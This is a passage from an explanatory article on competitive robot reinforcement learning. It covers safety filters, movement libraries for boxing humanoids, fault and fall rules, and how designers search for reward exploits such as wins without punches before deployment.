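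S2C's Elo rating was 139 and the next highest was 37, a gap that corresponds to winning about 64 percent of head-to-head games. Its exploitability was 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the others. Ignoring draws, S2C lost about 56 percent of games against its toughest opponent in the pool, while the others lost 77 to 88 percent against theirs.

Adding the filter after training made the other robots safer but hardly changed how often they won. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other only defends, the filter cut the win rate of the robots trained with early termination from 68 to 46 percent, and they broke the rules as often as before. They had not trained with the filter, so they kept choosing moves that it overrode.

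### When the opponent does not play safely

The theorem does not cover an opponent that takes risks. Suppose a defender stops only 20 percent of attacks when it plays safely, for an average score of −0.6. If diving across the attacker's path stops half of them and otherwise ends in a fall, a defender that dives averages 0. A perfect filter would still keep the attacker from falling or colliding, but the attacker would score less often than the equilibrium predicts.

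Four of the eight rivals had no filter, so the low exploitability figure is some evidence that reckless play does not easily beat S2C. But those robots were reckless because they had trained badly, and none had trained specifically to beat S2C. A robot that did might learn how close it must get to make the filter brake its opponent, and use that to steer the opponent around the field.

The hardware trials used an opponent with no filter at all, a person. The Go2 attacked in ten rounds and defended in ten with each method. The table gives the number of successful rounds out of ten:

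| Method | Touchdowns when attacking | No violation when attacking | Held out when defending | No violation when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows both faults that Wu and colleagues warn about. The robot broke a rule in every attack, and its safety record in defence was perfect because it wandered across the field without challenging anyone.

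With ten rounds per role, S2C's lead over early termination could be luck. The person also moved differently against each method, reaching an average peak speed of 2.1 metres per second against the S2C attacker and 0.7 against the PPO-Lagrangian one. S2C did better against faster play, though a person may run faster because the robot is hard to stop.

### Baiting a collision

Because the touchdown game blames the robot that is closing faster, a defender might win by stepping into a runner's path.

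This trick works less well against S2C than against an unfiltered robot. S2C's filter treats any collision as a failure, whoever would be at fault, so the attacker should brake or swerve. The defender then gains time and space instead of an instant win. That may be good defending, but it also lets a robot force a filtered opponent to give way by threatening to get hit. The S2C attacker broke a rule in two of its ten real rounds. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of these were falls, exits or collisions, so the table cannot show whether the person baited the robot.

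Other ways of assigning fault have flaws too. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) assigns fault to the vehicle behind, or to both if neither is clearly behind. A driver could then brake sharply and leave the follower with the penalty. Holding both at fault removes the incentive to bait the other into a collision, but in a match, a losing robot could then crash into its opponent to turn a certain loss into a draw. Wu and colleagues avoid this by always assigning fault to one side, which also keeps the game zero-sum, but means that a tiny difference in speed can decide the match.

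Responsibility can also be a matter of degree. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) gives each robot a weight that determines how far it will depart from its preferred movement to keep the group safe. A referee could use such weights to split a penalty, so that a robot that steps into another's path would also receive a share.

### Restricting how a robot can move

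A filter like S2C's would be useless in sumo, where the robots have to touch. For fighting robots, some researchers restrict the movements themselves.

In RoboStriker, a humanoid boxing system by Yin and colleagues, the fighting policy cannot command the robot's joints directly. The researchers recorded about 14 minutes of professional boxers, doubled the data by mirroring left and right, and trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy the movements. They then compressed what it had learned into a code of 32 numbers. A decoder network turns the code and the robot's current posture into target angles for 29 joints. The fighting policy chooses a new code 50 times a second, so it still decides when to step in, which way to move, and whether to punch or guard.

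A second restriction is a style reward, which makes up 20 percent of the total. Another network learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earns points when the two are hard to distinguish. The researchers tested each restriction separately in simulation:

| Version | Punches that landed | Time spent facing the opponent at striking distance | Bouts lost to full RoboStriker |
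|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoboStriker | 69% | 82% | – |
| Movement code, no style reward | 49% | 72% | 82% |
| Direct joint control, style reward | 29% | 47% | 92.5% |
| Direct joint control, no style reward | 14% | 32% | 100% |

Without the style reward, the robot approached aggressively but dropped its guard, struck erratically and took up unnatural postures. The codes alone therefore do not rule out strange movements, because a policy can combine them in an order that no boxer would use. The comparison with direct joint control is harder to interpret. Robots under direct control had to learn to balance while fighting, whereas the decoder could already keep the robot standing, so the gap reflects this advantage as well as the restriction on movement.

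The fighting policy also needed a carefully written reward. In the first version of their paper, dated February 2026, Yin and colleagues explain that simple rewards for contact often lead humanoids to push with their bodies, lean on the opponent or bump into it. They therefore count a hit only if the fist touches something, the opponent's torso registers a force, and the fist is moving towards the opponent at more than 1 metre per second. They measure this speed relative to the robot's own body, so a robot that walks into its opponent without moving its arms does not score a hit.

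The reward for the final stage partly reopens this gap, because it adds 0.3 points for each unit by which the force on the opponent's torso exceeds the force on the robot's own. If the units are newtons, a robot that leans a forearm on its opponent's chest with 100 newtons of force would earn 30 points per step, compared with 50 for a valid hit. The style reward may keep the robot punching rather than leaning.

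Yin and colleagues also found that robots win less often when their movement is restricted too much. Robots with a code of only 8 numbers moved stiffly and won 7 percent of their bouts against robots with a code of 32. Those with 16 numbers won 24 percent. Robots with 64 numbers won only 39 percent, which the researchers attribute to the larger space being harder to search.

Another drawback of a library of human movements is that it excludes movements humans don't make. The soccer robots of Haarnoja and colleagues turned quickly by pivoting on the corner of one foot, and this worked on hardware. A policy limited to recorded human footwork would probably never have found that move. Yin and colleagues had two real G1 robots box each other, and the robots stayed within their library, but the paper gives no scores or fall counts for them.

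### Winning without a punch

*HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the restriction better. All versions of its simulated boxer use the same ready-made controller, which handles balance and joints and does not change during training. A small network chooses 32 numbers, and a decoder expands them into 225 coordinates that give the controller target positions for the pelvis, wrists and ankles over the next tenth of a second. With the controller already built, training takes about seven minutes on one graphics card. In the last stage, the boxer fights a frozen copy of itself from an earlier stage.

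Six policies fought 50 bouts each in a league. The seven-minute boxer won 26, lost 17 and drew 7, and landed 76 scoring punches. A version that chose all 225 coordinates directly won 4, lost 22 and drew 24, and landed 3 scoring punches. Both versions could balance from the start, so the seven-minute boxer's smaller set of choices probably helped here, though Ma and colleagues trained each version only once.

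The restriction did not guarantee that the robots would win by boxing. A punch scores 1 point, but a robot that stays down for three seconds loses the bout and gives its opponent 1,000 points. Four of the seven-minute boxer's wins contained no scoring punch. A version that skipped the stage of imitating recorded movements landed no scoring punches in its 50 bouts but still won four. RoboStriker, which Ma and colleagues entered without retraining, landed 337 scoring punches and took 29, yet lost 22 bouts. In its ten bouts against the seven-minute boxer, it landed 85 punches to its opponent's 4, but it fell six times and lost four bouts.

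Making robots move like humans removes tactics such as fighting from the floor, but a robot can still win by staying upright while its opponent topples. If the designers want boxing, they also have to change the scoring. A robot counts as down when its pelvis or torso is less than 30 centimetres above the ring, so one that kneels but keeps both above that height is still in the fight.

Ma and colleagues also left the clock and the score out of their boxer's observations, so it cannot learn to run away when it is ahead or to take more risks when it is behind.

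### Rules about falling

Many sumo simulations count a fall as a loss, so a robot can win by toppling its opponent. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* uses different rules for simulated humanoid boxing. Punches drain the opponent's hit points, and the robot with more points left wins. If a robot falls or leaves the arena, the round is void.

Knocking the opponent over no longer wins, but the published rewards suggest a new exploit. A win is worth 30 points, a loss −30 and a fall −3. Near the end of a round, a robot that wins with probability p can expect about 60p − 30 points if it keeps fighting. If p is below 0.45, that is less than −3, so the robot would do better to fall on purpose. It could also escape a loss by knocking its opponent over. The paper does not report either tactic, but when Ma and colleagues entered one of these robots in their league,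 it fell five times in ten bouts against the seven-minute boxer, which never fell. The small penalty for falling may be part of the reason, though the robot was also in an unfamiliar arena.

### Training against a wider pool

Training against a pool of past opponents discourages tactics that beat only the latest one. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery*, the final policies won or drew more than half their games against every earlier version of themselves. Four people who played the sumo game against the ant won 2 of 20 games. But every opponent in such a pool is a version of the same robot, so they may all lack the same tactic.

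Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained their racing drones against outside policies a quarter of the time. These opponents came from a fixed set of 20, including four that had trained alone for speed and ignored other drones. In simulated races against copies of themselves, drones trained this way crashed 23 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for drones that had trained alone. In four real races with three of these drones and a Swiss champion pilot, the drones completed 92 percent of the course on average and the champion 58 percent.

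The safer drones were only 0.03 seconds slower per lap in simulation, but the reckless ones still took first place most often because they were fast in the races they finished. Geles and colleagues note that recklessness may be the better strategy if only first place counts. When the scoring rewards a tactic like this, training against a wider pool of opponents cannot remove it.

### Looking for exploits before deployment

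None of these remedies prevents every unwanted strategy, so designers also need to search for exploits. No single paper describes a complete procedure for this, but the experiments suggest one.

Preventing unwanted strategies starts with many training runs. A tactic that appears in one run out of ten has a 41 percent chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 88 percent chance in twenty. Someone should watch matches from every run, because an automated check can only detect behaviour its author anticipated.

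The program should also record every contact and the cause of every win. Ma and colleagues save the robots' movements, contacts and the referee's decisions, so they can replay a bout without simulating it again and easily find suspicious wins, such as those without a punch. In sumo, a useful log would record which parts touched in the last two seconds, whether the quadruped's body was on the floor, and where the winner's feet were when the match ended. The foot positions would show how a quadruped drags a rover out without leaving the ring itself. If a tactic does not occur in 300 matches, it probably occurs in fewer than 1 percent of matches overall.

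Next, the designers freeze the policy and train new attackers against it, with no filter or style reward to constrain them. They should reward some attackers for the suspected exploit. To test the touchdown game's fault rule, for instance, they could reward an attacker only for collisions in which the other robot is at fault. If the attacker soon learns to cause them, the rule needs changing.

The designers then repeat the matches with different friction, a shorter time step or another simulator to see whether the odd tactics survive. A robot's basic skills can survive such a change. The robots in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery* trained in the Isaac Lab simulator, and people successfully steered them through mazes in another simulator, MuJoCo, in at least 84 percent of attempts.

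Every fix changes which strategies are rewarded, so designers need another round of training and testing. They also need to measure what the robot has lost. After retraining with the new rule, they can compare the old and new policies under the old rules and against opponents that neither has faced. If the new policy wins far less often than the old one against those opponents, this suggests that the ban removed a general skill along with the exploit.

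In the rover experiment, a ban on touching legs would leave the rover almost no way to push an ANYmal, because it can reach little else. A limit on the force of a blow would still allow slow shoves, but these can also slide a foot inwards and tip the robot. Declaring the match void when a quadruped falls would leave the rover free to push, but a quadruped about to cross the line could then avoid losing by falling over.
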